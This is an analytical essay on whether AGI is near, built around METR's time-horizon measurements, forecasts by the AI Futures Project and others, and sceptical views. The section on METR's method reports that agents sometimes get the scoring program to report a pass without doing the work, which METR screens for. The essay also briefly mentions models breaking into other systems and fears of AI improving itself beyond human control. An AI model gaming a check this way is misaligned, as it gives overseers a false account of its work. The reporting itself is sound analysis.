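People who think that AGI is near usually start from the time horizon. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measures it on software tasks by comparing the agents' success with how long skilled people need. The argument from this measure to AGI has four premises:

1. The length of task that an agent can complete reflects something general.
2. That length doubles at a steady rate.
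3. Most valuable work consists of long tasks, so agents that can do long tasks can do most valuable work.
4. Agents that do AI research will make the doublings come faster.

People who hold this view acknowledge that the length of the tasks agents can complete may not reflect general ability. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, concedes that METR tests only coding, which AI companies concentrate on. However, it finds that progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks, also became about twice as fast in early 2024. This makes it less likely that the acceleration is limited to METR's tasks, though it does not show that agents are improving equally at work that no benchmark covers.

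Forecasts depend heavily on how quickly the length of tasks that agents can complete doubles. METR first estimated a doubling time of seven months, but its data for 2024 and 2025 suggested about three and a half months. Sequoia used the slower figure when it predicted that agents would reliably do a day's expert work by 2028, a year's by 2034 and a century's by 2037. Going from 30-minute tasks to tasks that take a working year of about 2,000 hours requires twelve doublings, which would take about seven years at the slower rate and three and a half years at the faster one.

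*METR Time Horizons* argues that at least one of three things must happen: agents master the benchmarks without becoming AGI, the fast doubling of time horizons slows in 2026 or 2027, or AGI arrives in the late 2020s. The essay's best guess is a slowdown, because companies cannot keep multiplying the computing power they use for reinforcement learning.

Agents might not need time horizons as long as the projects they work on. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) points out that one person has to debug a failing test from start to finish, but a team can split a month's work into parts. Most large software projects may be collections of tasks lasting a few weeks. If so, agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks might make progress on a project of any size, with some managing the others. Cotra doubts this would fully work, because people benefit from understanding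 the whole project and because splitting six months of work cleanly might itself take two months.

Members of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, also have a major disagreement about how long a horizon is enough. In a discussion of their forecasts from April 2026 on the group's blog, Lifland explained that Kokotajlo expected full automation of coding to need an 80% time horizon of one year, while Lifland expected it to need 125 years. The difference is seven doublings, which would take about 31 months at a constant 4.5 months each. In the group's model, they delay full automation by only 14 months because the doublings get shorter.

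One reason they get shorter is that AI speeds up AI research. In September, OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI also warns that writing code faster does not speed up research to the same extent, because other steps and the supply of computing power become bottlenecks. Fortune (2026) reports that many safety experts fear an "intelligence explosion", in which AI that improves AI gets beyond human control.

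### How the forecasts have moved

The scenario *AI 2027* by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described AI taking over AI research during 2027. They considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but their medians (the dates by which they thought AGI was as likely as not to have arrived) were somewhat later. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) moved the forecast for full automation of coding about three to five years later, largely because the group now expected less help from AI before that point.

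Then progress sped up. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the 50% time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a likely range of 15 to 40. The best model at the time managed about five hours. By early March METR had put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a plausible range of 5 to 66. That was half of Cotra's forecast with ten months left in the year, and Cotra called the forecast much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours instead. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) also brought its dates forward, citing faster doubling and the rapid adoption of coding agents.

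The largest revision came in November, after METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI was responsible for around 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given such a speedup less than a 4% chance. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, added that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

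The forecasts in the table refer to three milestones. A company has *full coding automation* when it would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI coders. It has a *superhuman AI researcher* when it would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. *Expert-level AI* is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental work and comes closest to most definitions of AGI.

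| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | Full coding automation | Median mid-2028, previously late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Lifland, AI Futures Project | Full coding automation | Median mid-2030, previously early 2032 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo, as Lifland and colleagues report | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% before 2029 |
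| September 2026 | OpenAI | Automated AI researcher working under human supervision | Target of March 2028 |
| November 2026 | Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely during 2027 |
| November 2026 | Lifland and colleagues | Expert-level AI | 35–65% before 2028 |

The November forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development, so they estimate what is technically possible. Other forecasters are more cautious. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He worries that some people are overreacting and asks why they needed METR to convince them of what Anthropic and OpenAI were already reporting about their own pace. In early September, before METR's report, a reader of the AI Futures Project's blog noted that the median forecast for AGI on the prediction site Metaculus was February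 2033.

People who expected fast progress have recently been more accurate. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts and found nearly all of them too slow. For example, most forecasters on one panel expected the 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. The *AI 2027* scenario was also too fast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) first estimated actual progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace, then later raised the figure to 75%.

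The same record gives less support to the premise about valuable work. Todd and most other forecasters expected little effect on employment or economic output by now, and they were right. Agents can now do much longer tasks but have not yet changed the economy much, either because companies adopt new technology slowly or because the tasks agents can do are less central to most jobs than the trend argument assumes.

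### Where the forecasts could go wrong

Forecasts that AGI is near depend most on agents speeding up AI research. This premise can make up for weakness in the others. Agents might be good at coding and AI research but mediocre at everything else, in which case task length would not reflect general ability. They would still bring AGI closer if they could do the research that leads to it. The same premise explains why forecasters changed their dates so much in November after a report about one company, even though Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

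In August the AI Futures Project added a forecasting method based on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so the method subtracts 1 and assumes that the remainder grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 at the time, that the remainder would double every five months, and that coding would be fully automated at an uplift of 20. On these estimates, the remainder grows from 1 to 19 in about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts full coding automation in May 2028. Starting from an uplift of 1.04, which Kokotajlo regarded as roughly the lowest plausible value, moves the date to the spring of 2030.

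A reader raised a deeper problem on the AI Futures Project's blog. If AI only multiplies what programmers do, then any multiple of zero programmers is still zero, so even a huge uplift doesn't necessarily mean a company can do without them. The reply was that AI is taking over more of the work, and that uplift is a reasonable measure of how much is left. That seems right if the remaining work resembles what agents have already taken over, but it may not. OpenAI found that high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of what its researchers' agents produced, and people there still decide which ideas to pursue.

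Forecasters call this kind of judgment "research taste", and they disagree about how fast AI is acquiring it. When Lifland used a lower estimate of that speed in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the time from full coding automation to superintelligence rose from 1 year to 1.75 years. Brendan Halstead, another member of the group, thinks growth in uplift could also slow if agents' honesty and judgment improve more slowly than their technical skill.

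These forecasters have been fairly clear about what would change their minds. The AI Futures Project compares events with the pace of *AI 2027* and adjusts its dates, which it has moved both earlier and later. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a return to seven-month doublings would have been a reason to expect AGI later. Mowshowitz would be surprised, but not shocked, if nobody slowed development and there was still nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2028.

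## The case that agents' gains do not show general intelligence is near

Most people who doubt that AGI is near accept that agents have become much better, but dispute what follows from it. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, breaks the opposing view into three claims: AI will soon do most of the work of building better AI; this will quickly produce systems that surpass the most capable people at virtually every mental task; and those systems will transform the world very soon after they arrive. Each of the first two claims could be true even if the next is false. The argument that agents lack essential abilities is directed mainly at the second claim, and the argument that AI is an ordinary technology is directed mainly at the third.

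### AI as an ordinary technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor class AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world without anyone having to think of them as a new species. The word "normal" has confused many readers, so Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that it does not mean mundane or predictable. In a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan compared AI's importance with that of the industrial revolution and added, "We're not AI skeptics."

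The argument draws on research into how inventions spread. Somebody discovers a method, companies turn it into products, a few people adopt the products, and eventually organizations change how they work. In slides titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan gives the language model as an example of the first stage and an AI code editor as an example of the second. A person who uses the editor to make a simple app is an early adopter. A better model speeds up the first stage, but the later stages have their own obstacles.

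Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that AI may well speed up drug discovery. But new drugs still have to go through clinical trials, which take years because of regulations and safety risks, and finding more promising drugs would not shorten those trials. Kapoor and colleagues want to find out how to speed up trials, for example by doing some of the testing in computer simulations. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but think that people and organizations will determine the pace of change.

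If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, it is not surprising that agents improved faster than most forecasters expected while the economy barely changed, because the length of task an agent can complete measures progress in the first stage only.

### Dependability as a separate obstacle

Slow adoption is only part of the explanation. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan argue in *New Paper* that agents also fail in ways that make them hard to use. They tested 14 models released over 18 months and found that accuracy had improved substantially, but dependability, which they measured in twelve ways, had improved only modestly. They suggest this could be one reason agents do so well on benchmarks but have had such gradual economic effects.

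An agent that can tell when it is likely to be wrong can save much more work than an equally accurate one that can't. Suppose two agents each process 1,000 invoices and get 20 wrong. The first agent's mistakes are all on the 20 invoices in foreign currencies, and it flags those, so an accountant only has to check 20. The second agent's mistakes could be on any of the invoices, and it is equally confident about every answer, so the accountant has to check all 1,000.

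The earlier calculation, in which delegating to an agent that often failed could still save its user time, assumed that a person would review the result. Rabanser and colleagues agree that tools under human review can be less dependable, and they apply their strictest standard to agents that act alone. Undependable agents can therefore be very useful, but how much work they do depends on how many people are available to check it.

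The post also gives reasons its conclusions could be wrong. One is that any list of dependability metrics is partly subjective. Rabanser and colleagues fixed their list before running the experiments so that their expectation of slow progress could not influence it, but a different list might show a different trend.

Agents might also become so accurate that nobody minds if the remaining failures are unpredictable. Rabanser and colleagues say that agents acting alone where the stakes are high need a success rate between 99.9% and 99.999%, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on track to reach it. An agent that made 10,000 payments a day would make 100 errors a day at a 99% success rate, ten a day at 99.9%, and one every ten days at 99.999%.

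Finally, dependability could be improving fast even if it is improving more slowly than accuracy. If the recent trend continued in a straight line, agents would be perfectly dependable in three years. Rabanser and colleagues reject the straight line because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. Suppose a dependability score rises from 85% to 90% in a year. If it keeps gaining five points a year, it reaches 100% in two more years. If instead the gap to 100% keeps shrinking by a third each year, as it did from 15 points to 10, the score takes nearly six more years to reach 99% and more than eleven to reach 99.9%. After one more year, the two forecasts would still be less than two points apart (95% and 93.3%), so we can't tell from a short record which is right.

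### What would count against the ordinary-technology view

Agents that handled high-stakes work alone, at the success rates Rabanser and colleagues specify, would remove one of the two obstacles. Testing the claim about slow adoption would take different evidence. Narayanan says that no milestone a company reaches in the laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work, so rapid job losses across many fields soon after such a milestone would count heavily against the view.

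Narayanan also says the framework holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past, such as AI that improves itself. METR's November report on AI's part in speeding up Anthropic's research makes that exception look more important than it did in July. Five days after that report, Kapoor and colleagues announced a research organization, STABL, and made measuring progress toward self-improving AI the first item on its agenda. They object that most existing measures use checkable tasks, and they see a "growing chasm" between agents' performance on those and on open-ended work. In their first test of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that agents wrote. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models, and the results could show that they are wrong.

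People who think AGI is near can reply, as theahura (2026) does in *AI is not a normal technology*, that the whole dispute depends on whether AI will eventually do everything a person can do, only better. If it will, then almost by definition no jobs will be left for people. theahura also proposes that companies could get there by paying people to record themselves doing any task and then training the next model on the recordings. On this view, existing firms' slow adoption of AI hardly matters, since AI could also manage the change.

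This is a good reply to the claim that offices will always need people to run them. It works less well for the clinical trial, because even a perfect researcher has to wait a year to see whether a drug causes harm by then, unless someone finds a reliable way to find out sooner.

Others object that Narayanan and Kapoor concede too much to call AI a "normal technology." *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* reads Narayanan's comments as allowing for gradual progress toward something very like AGI over the next few decades. oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, thinks that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labor market in 2035, but that AI may still change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology. Neither objection undermines the claim about speed. They show that someone can hold the normal-technology view and still expect AGI,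 though not soon.

### Abilities that agents lack

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a podcast, used to give a different explanation for the slow economic effects, that language models lacked some fundamental abilities. In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) concluded from more than a hundred hours of trying to build AI tools for the podcast that these gaps made it "genuinely hard to get normal humanlike labor" out of the models. Patel denied that large companies were failing to transform their work because their managers were too stodgy.

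The most important of these was continual learning, the ability to keep getting better at a job by doing it. Training sets the billions of numbers that store a model's knowledge, and ordinary use does not change them. An agent therefore takes nothing from one job to the next except any notes its scaffold saves. A note can hold a rule such as "cut long introductions", but a human video editor who works with the same host for six months also learns what that host finds dull or funny, and neither of them could write most of it down.

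One obstacle to training a model on each new job is that the new training can overwrite what the model already knew, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and Khurram Javed argue in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* that this problem is "totally curable". They believe the world is far too complex for any agent or simulation to capture in advance, so an agent must keep updating what it knows from its own experience. Sutton puts language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence. The two have founded a company to build agents that learn this way, so they have an interest in these claims. The lack of continual learning is a gap today, but it may not hold AI back for long if they are right that forgetting can be cured.

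Agents also lack judgment about what is worth doing. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel (2026) quotes in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, accepts that AI is starting to automate mathematical proof but sees "very little evidence" that it can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) expects something similar in AI research. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, he predicts that within a few years models will be superhuman at engineering large computing systems. That would make experiments much easier to run without making the models "dramatically different in nature". Good ideas would become more valuable because they would be easy to carry out.

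Agents may also do poorly on unfamiliar tasks. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", meaning that they apply less of what they have learned to new situations. If so, success on many familiar kinds of task would make an agent look more general than it is.

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, said in early 2026 that AGI "could arrive in 5 years". Todd takes this to imply that AGI is not here yet, and lists tasks that current systems did worse than almost anyone. They could not manage projects lasting more than a couple of days, such as getting a contractor to decorate a bathroom, or run a vending machine while somebody was trying to scam them. They also couldn't learn from experience that went back more than about a week. Models released since early 2026 may do some of this better. Five years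 is soon by most standards, so Hassabis's forecast gives little support to the view that AGI is far away.

*Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* makes a much stronger version of the missing-abilities argument. It lists six problems (planning at several levels of detail, continual learning, learning from video, learning from little data, generalization, and reliability) and asserts that language models have made no progress on any of them. That goes too far, since even Rabanser and colleagues, who think reliability is a serious barrier, measured some improvement in it. A more defensible claim is that agents are improving more slowly on these problems than on checkable tasks.

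### Two skeptics who changed their minds

The best-known statement of this argument comes from Andrej Karpathy, who said in October 2025 that the "year of agents" would more likely take a decade. As Willison recounts in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy was thinking of an agent as an employee or intern you might hire, and said current agents could not do that work. But Karpathy changed his view within two months. According to Wiblin (2026), he described agents as "slop" in October and as "alien tools" that were "rocking the profession" in December, so it is misleading to quote the "decade of agents" as his current opinion. His reversal was about programming, though, and Wiblin still regards the gap between clean tasks and messy real-world work as one of the four biggest open questions in forecasting AGI.

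Patel's change of mind did not depend on agents acquiring the missing ability. In December 2025 Patel expected companies to release something they would call continual learning during 2026, but thought matching people at it might take another five to ten years. By November 2026 Patel expected AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, possibly as early as 2027. Yet in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still calls GPT-6 a narrow intelligence that can solve a Millennium Prize problem but "can't be my video editor".

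The new argument is that AI research suits the abilities agents already have. OpenAI's system solved that mathematical problem in 88 hours, and Patel points out that it did so without what Ord finds missing, the ability to ask powerful questions. Progress in AI research is also fairly easy to check, for example by measuring how well a new model predicts text it has not seen. AI companies mostly care whether a method works and don't need a theory of why, so they could gain a lot from agents that try one combination of known ideas after another. Patel adds that improvements found on narrow problems tend to spread to other problems. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to translate text, and they developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programs. Patel therefore expects agents that are good at little except research to make as much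 progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6, and expects the resulting models to have the abilities that agents lack today.

This is the best reply to the missing-abilities argument, because it accepts nearly all of the argument. An earlier reply, Mowshowitz's *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* (2025), maintains that language models could transform the economy even if they never learned on the job, since people would gradually arrange work around what the models can do. That may be true, but such an economic impact wouldn't show that general intelligence is near.

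Patel's argument is weakest at the step from research skill to general ability. Cindy Wu objected that most of the work of making AGI is turning vague ideas into measures that a system cannot cheat on. Patel answers partly with a study of the data and model designs used between 2019 and 2026. Better data explained more of the progress than better designs did, and most of the better data came from improved filtering and model-generated text. AI researchers can filter data and generate text without knowing much about other fields. However, filtering cannot recover knowledge that was never recorded, which includes most of what the video editor learns in six months.

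Tadepalli (2026) writes in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that METR's report is evidence that AI is automating AI research, but that people who expect AGI to take a long time mostly doubt the next step, from a superhuman AI researcher to a system that matches experts in everything. They think that step may need data from outside AI research, which takes time to collect, and METR's findings have no bearing on that. Tadepalli finds the idea plausible but hasn't thought about it enough to argue for it. Mowshowitz lists several people who shortened their forecasts after the report, and if Tadepalli is right, some of them shortened their forecasts too much.

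### The charge that companies oversell their demonstrations

Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the linguist Emily Bender raise the more basic objection that much of the evidence is advertising. *主張：「超知能」近づく？ AI企業の誇大宣伝にだまされるな* (Gebru and Bender, 2026), the Japanese version of an essay for *MIT Technology Review*, discusses a summer when AI companies announced mathematical breakthroughs, skill at finding security flaws, and break-ins to other systems by their own models. Gebru and Bender argue that these looked much less impressive once independent experts had examined them, because the break-ins mainly revealed poor security and the mathematics was less original than it seemed. They also object to phrases such as "rogue model", which make a product sound powerful and shift the blame for harm from the company to its software.

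In *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism*, Bender, Hanna and Muldowney (2026) criticize both AI's promoters and those who predict disaster for believing that powerful, autonomous AI is inevitable. Bender (2026) notes that AI researchers have overpromised before and lost funding when the results disappointed. In November, Gebru again discussed the talk of superintelligence in an interview with Duran (2026), *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)*, including whether it is a marketing scheme to gain resources and power.

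Gebru and Bender are right that the companies have strong incentives to exaggerate, and a good deal of the case for imminent AGI rests on what companies report about themselves. Their point about mathematics has not held up as well. OpenAI published hundreds more results in October, and a computer has checked its proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. Experts can argue about how much of such a proof is new, but a false proof would fail the check however it was marketed. The objection is much stronger for claims that outsiders can't check, such as how much AI has sped up a company's own research. METR's independent report is a partial answer, despite the redactions. If outside experts had full access and confirmed what companies say about open-ended work, Gebru and Bender's argument would be much weaker.

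### Tests for the missing abilities

Several of the people in this debate have suggested tests that would be hard to pass without the abilities in question. None is perfect.

| Ability | What an agent would have to do | Who suggests it | Difficulty with the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting learning | Work as well as an intern or employee you would hire | Karpathy, according to Willison | An agent might pass in programming and nowhere else |
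| Judgment | Do open-ended AI research that expert reviewers accept | Kapoor and colleagues | Reviewers disagree, and a person may have chosen the topic |
| Coping with the unfamiliar | Master a new video game as fast as a person does | Patel | Practice on many similar games could help |
| Original discovery | Work out general relativity from texts written before 1700 | Patel | No person has done it; Einstein had two more centuries of physics to build on |

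Video games are the easiest of these to arrange, and ARC-AGI-3 already uses them. The important result is how quickly an agent learns a game, because winning after thousands of attempts shows persistence but little skill at learning.

*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that the researcher Ege Erdil expects AI to be able to beat any game on the online store Steam by next year, and to control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. But Erdil doesn't expect full automation until around 2040, so an agent that beat every game on Steam would confirm Erdil's forecast without showing that AGI was near.

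Erdil also gives about a 20% chance that rapidly self-improving AI will surpass every human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano, another AI researcher, sees a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow a government within a year, if nobody slows development. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. If 2027 ends with agents that win every game but still can't replace Patel's video editor, Erdil will have been closer to the truth.

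## What the measurements of task length show

Both sides of the dispute about AGI use METR's time horizons as evidence, and METR's chart of them is well known outside the field. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who called the chart "many people's first introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal". The chart gives each model a single length of time. That number comes from timed work by people, about a thousand runs by an agent and a fitted curve, and all three affect what it means.

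### How METR gets the number

For most of 2026, METR used a suite of 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained and checkable. The shortest take a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours.

METR begins by timing professionals who have about five years of relevant experience on average, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. For two people, this is the square root of the product of their times, so one hour and four hours give two hours, while an ordinary average would give two and a half. The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) note in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that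 METR had no valid human time for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

METR then connects the model to a scaffold and runs it six times on each task. Agents sometimes get the scoring program to report a pass without doing the work, so METR searches the runs for this kind of cheating, and several people review the suspicious ones.

The last step is to fit a curve that relates the agent's chance of success, *S*, to the time *t* that a task takes a person:

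*S*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon. When a task is that long, *t*/*h* is 1 and the chance of success is one half. *β* sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the *h* and *β* that make the observed passes and failures most likely, and gives less weight to each task from a large family of similar tasks.

METR's results for Claude Opus 4.6 correspond to a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and a *β* of about 0.6. With these values, the curve predicts success on 93% of 10-minute tasks, 82% of one-hour tasks, 66% of four-hour tasks and 40% of 24-hour tasks. The agent's 80% horizon is about 1 hour 10 minutes, a tenth of its 50% horizon.

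The way agents work doesn't require this particular curve. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's method to a collection of mathematical puzzles and compares METR's curve with one on which the success rate falls exponentially as the time humans need increases. The two curves rank the models similarly and give similar horizons. The study treats a horizon as a summary of results on one benchmark, and that summary depends on the people and tasks the testers chose.

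METR tests how much the horizon depends on the choice of tasks by drawing many new suites at random from the original one, allowing tasks to repeat, and fitting the curve to each. It then reports the range that contains 95% of the resulting horizons. A wide range means that a somewhat different set of tasks could have produced a very different horizon.

### What a time horizon does not mean

A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person 12 hours. It measures how hard the tasks are, not how long an agent can work unattended. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go and have less to look up. Spending three days on an easy task would not raise an agent's horizon. The third stage of OpenAI's scale, agents that act for several days on a user's behalf, is about elapsed time, so METR's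 results do not show whether anyone has reached it.

Doubling the horizon also doesn't make an agent twice as good, although Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) described METR's trend that way. If an agent's horizon grows from one hour to two and *β* stays at 0.6, its chance of completing a one-hour task rises from 50% to 60%. That improvement is useful, but a user who gave the agent only one-hour tasks might not notice it for a while.

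An agent's 50% time horizon averages over tasks that suit the agent and tasks that don't, so the agent doesn't have a 50% chance of success on every task of that length. METR looked at tasks close to the horizon of GPT-5, which was then about 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 always succeeded at around a third of them, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Across the whole data set, Nguyen and Fithian found that all of a model's runs on a given task had the same result in 83% of cases. If runs were independent and the fitted curves were right, that would happen in only about 60% of cases.

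The length of a task is also different from the amount of work in it. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could do them at once. A long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to somebody who remembers the earlier ones. Cotra suggests that agents with 80-hour horizons might manage projects of any size by splitting them up. On METR's measure, a project that splits cleanly is only as long as its longest part.

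Finally, a task that METR rates at eight hours may take an employee who knows the project much less than a day. METR times people who have never seen the project before, and compares them to a new hire or a freelance contractor. Someone who had maintained the online shop's code for years could have repaired the crashing product page much faster. An agent that matches the newcomer on a two-hour task might therefore be doing what the shop's own programmer does in 20 minutes.

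### The results so far

METR introduced the measure in March 2025. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about an hour, and horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In early 2026 METR released a revised suite, Time Horizon 1.1, which added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53 others, often because instructions were confusing or an agent could cheat. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

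| Model | Released | Horizon on the first suite | Horizon on Time Horizon 1.1 | 95% interval on Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5 min | 3.5 min | 1.6–7 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 min | 1 h | 32 min – 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 h 34 min | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min – 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 18 min | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min – 8 h |
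| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min – 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | 11 h 59 min | about 5–66 h |

Anyone who quotes a horizon should therefore name the version. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of METR's researchers, gives Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes, which was correct on the older suite. In March 2026 METR found that its software had been making the curves slightly too shallow. Correcting this lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, and Opus 4.6's fell from about 14.5 hours to just under 12. The other Time Horizon 1.1 figures in the table date from before the correction.

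In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and estimated its horizon at 16 hours or more. Only five tasks in the suite were that long, so METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. An agent that passes nearly every task in the suite would get much the same results whether its horizon was 20 hours or 200.

METR published new measurements on November 20, 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new suite includes tasks far longer than the old ones, and some that call for judgment, on which models still did worse than people. Press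 reports gave different figures for the best horizon. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cited another outlet's figure of "about a work week", which would be nearer 40 hours than 27.

The 27 hours and Opus 4.6's 12 hours come from different task suites, so comparing them would give a misleading growth rate. A horizon of 12 hours in February that doubled every 3.6 months would have reached nearly 70 hours by November. Either the new tasks are harder for their length, or the old suite gave figures that were too high near its upper end, or both. With a month of the year to go, METR's published figure is closer to the 24 hours that Cotra predicted in January than to the revised guess of more than 100, although Cotra made both forecasts with the old tasks in mind.

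The doubling time depends on the period as well as the suite:

| Models released | Doubling time, first suite (95% interval) | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

(The figure of 197 days uses the first suite for models from before 2023, which METR did not test again.)

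Both suites show faster growth in recent years. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* put the newer pace at about a tenfold increase per year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, so the slowdown it predicted had not arrived by November 2026. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also found an acceleration on three measures, but these are concentrated in programming and mathematics, and Epoch AI warns that progress may have sped up less on tasks whose answers are harder to check. The acceleration on other benchmarks is therefore weaker evidence that METR's tasks are not a special case, since those benchmarks may be special in the same way.

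### How far off a horizon could be

The interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide because the suite has few long tasks. Of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, only 5 had usable human completion times, and the lengths of the other 26 were estimates. Adding more long tasks is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

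Even with the same tasks, other reasonable ways of analyzing the results give different answers. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) tried several on Opus 4.6:

| Analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 11 h 59 min |
| Treating every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success | about 9 h |
| Rough correction for errors in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
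| Leaving out tasks that are publicly available | 7 h 11 min |

In the second row, a perfect record on short tasks oddly lowers the agent's 50% horizon by a quarter, while its 80% horizon almost doubles, to over two hours. Agents occasionally fail at very easy tasks, and the standard curve can only account for these failures by sloping gently. The slope stays gentle for long tasks, because there are too few of them to correct it, so the curve crosses 50% later. Without the failures on easy tasks, the curve is steeper. The 80% figure therefore gives a better idea of which tasks an agent usually completes, while the 50% figure for a top model depends a surprising amount on its failures at trivial ones.

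The human times contain large errors. METR estimates that 80% of attempts are within a factor of about three of the task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. The tasks that appear longest are the most likely to have been overestimated, because an overestimate makes a task appear longer. METR's correction for this is very uncertain, with a plausible range from no reduction in the horizon to a 60% reduction.

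Anthropic could have trained Opus 4.6 on the public tasks, but it told METR that it had not, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorized the relevant tasks. Nearly all of the difference came from a handful of public tasks about improving machine-learning programs, a kind of work Opus 4.6 also does well elsewhere. METR's explanation, that a few tasks can have a large effect on the result, seems more likely.

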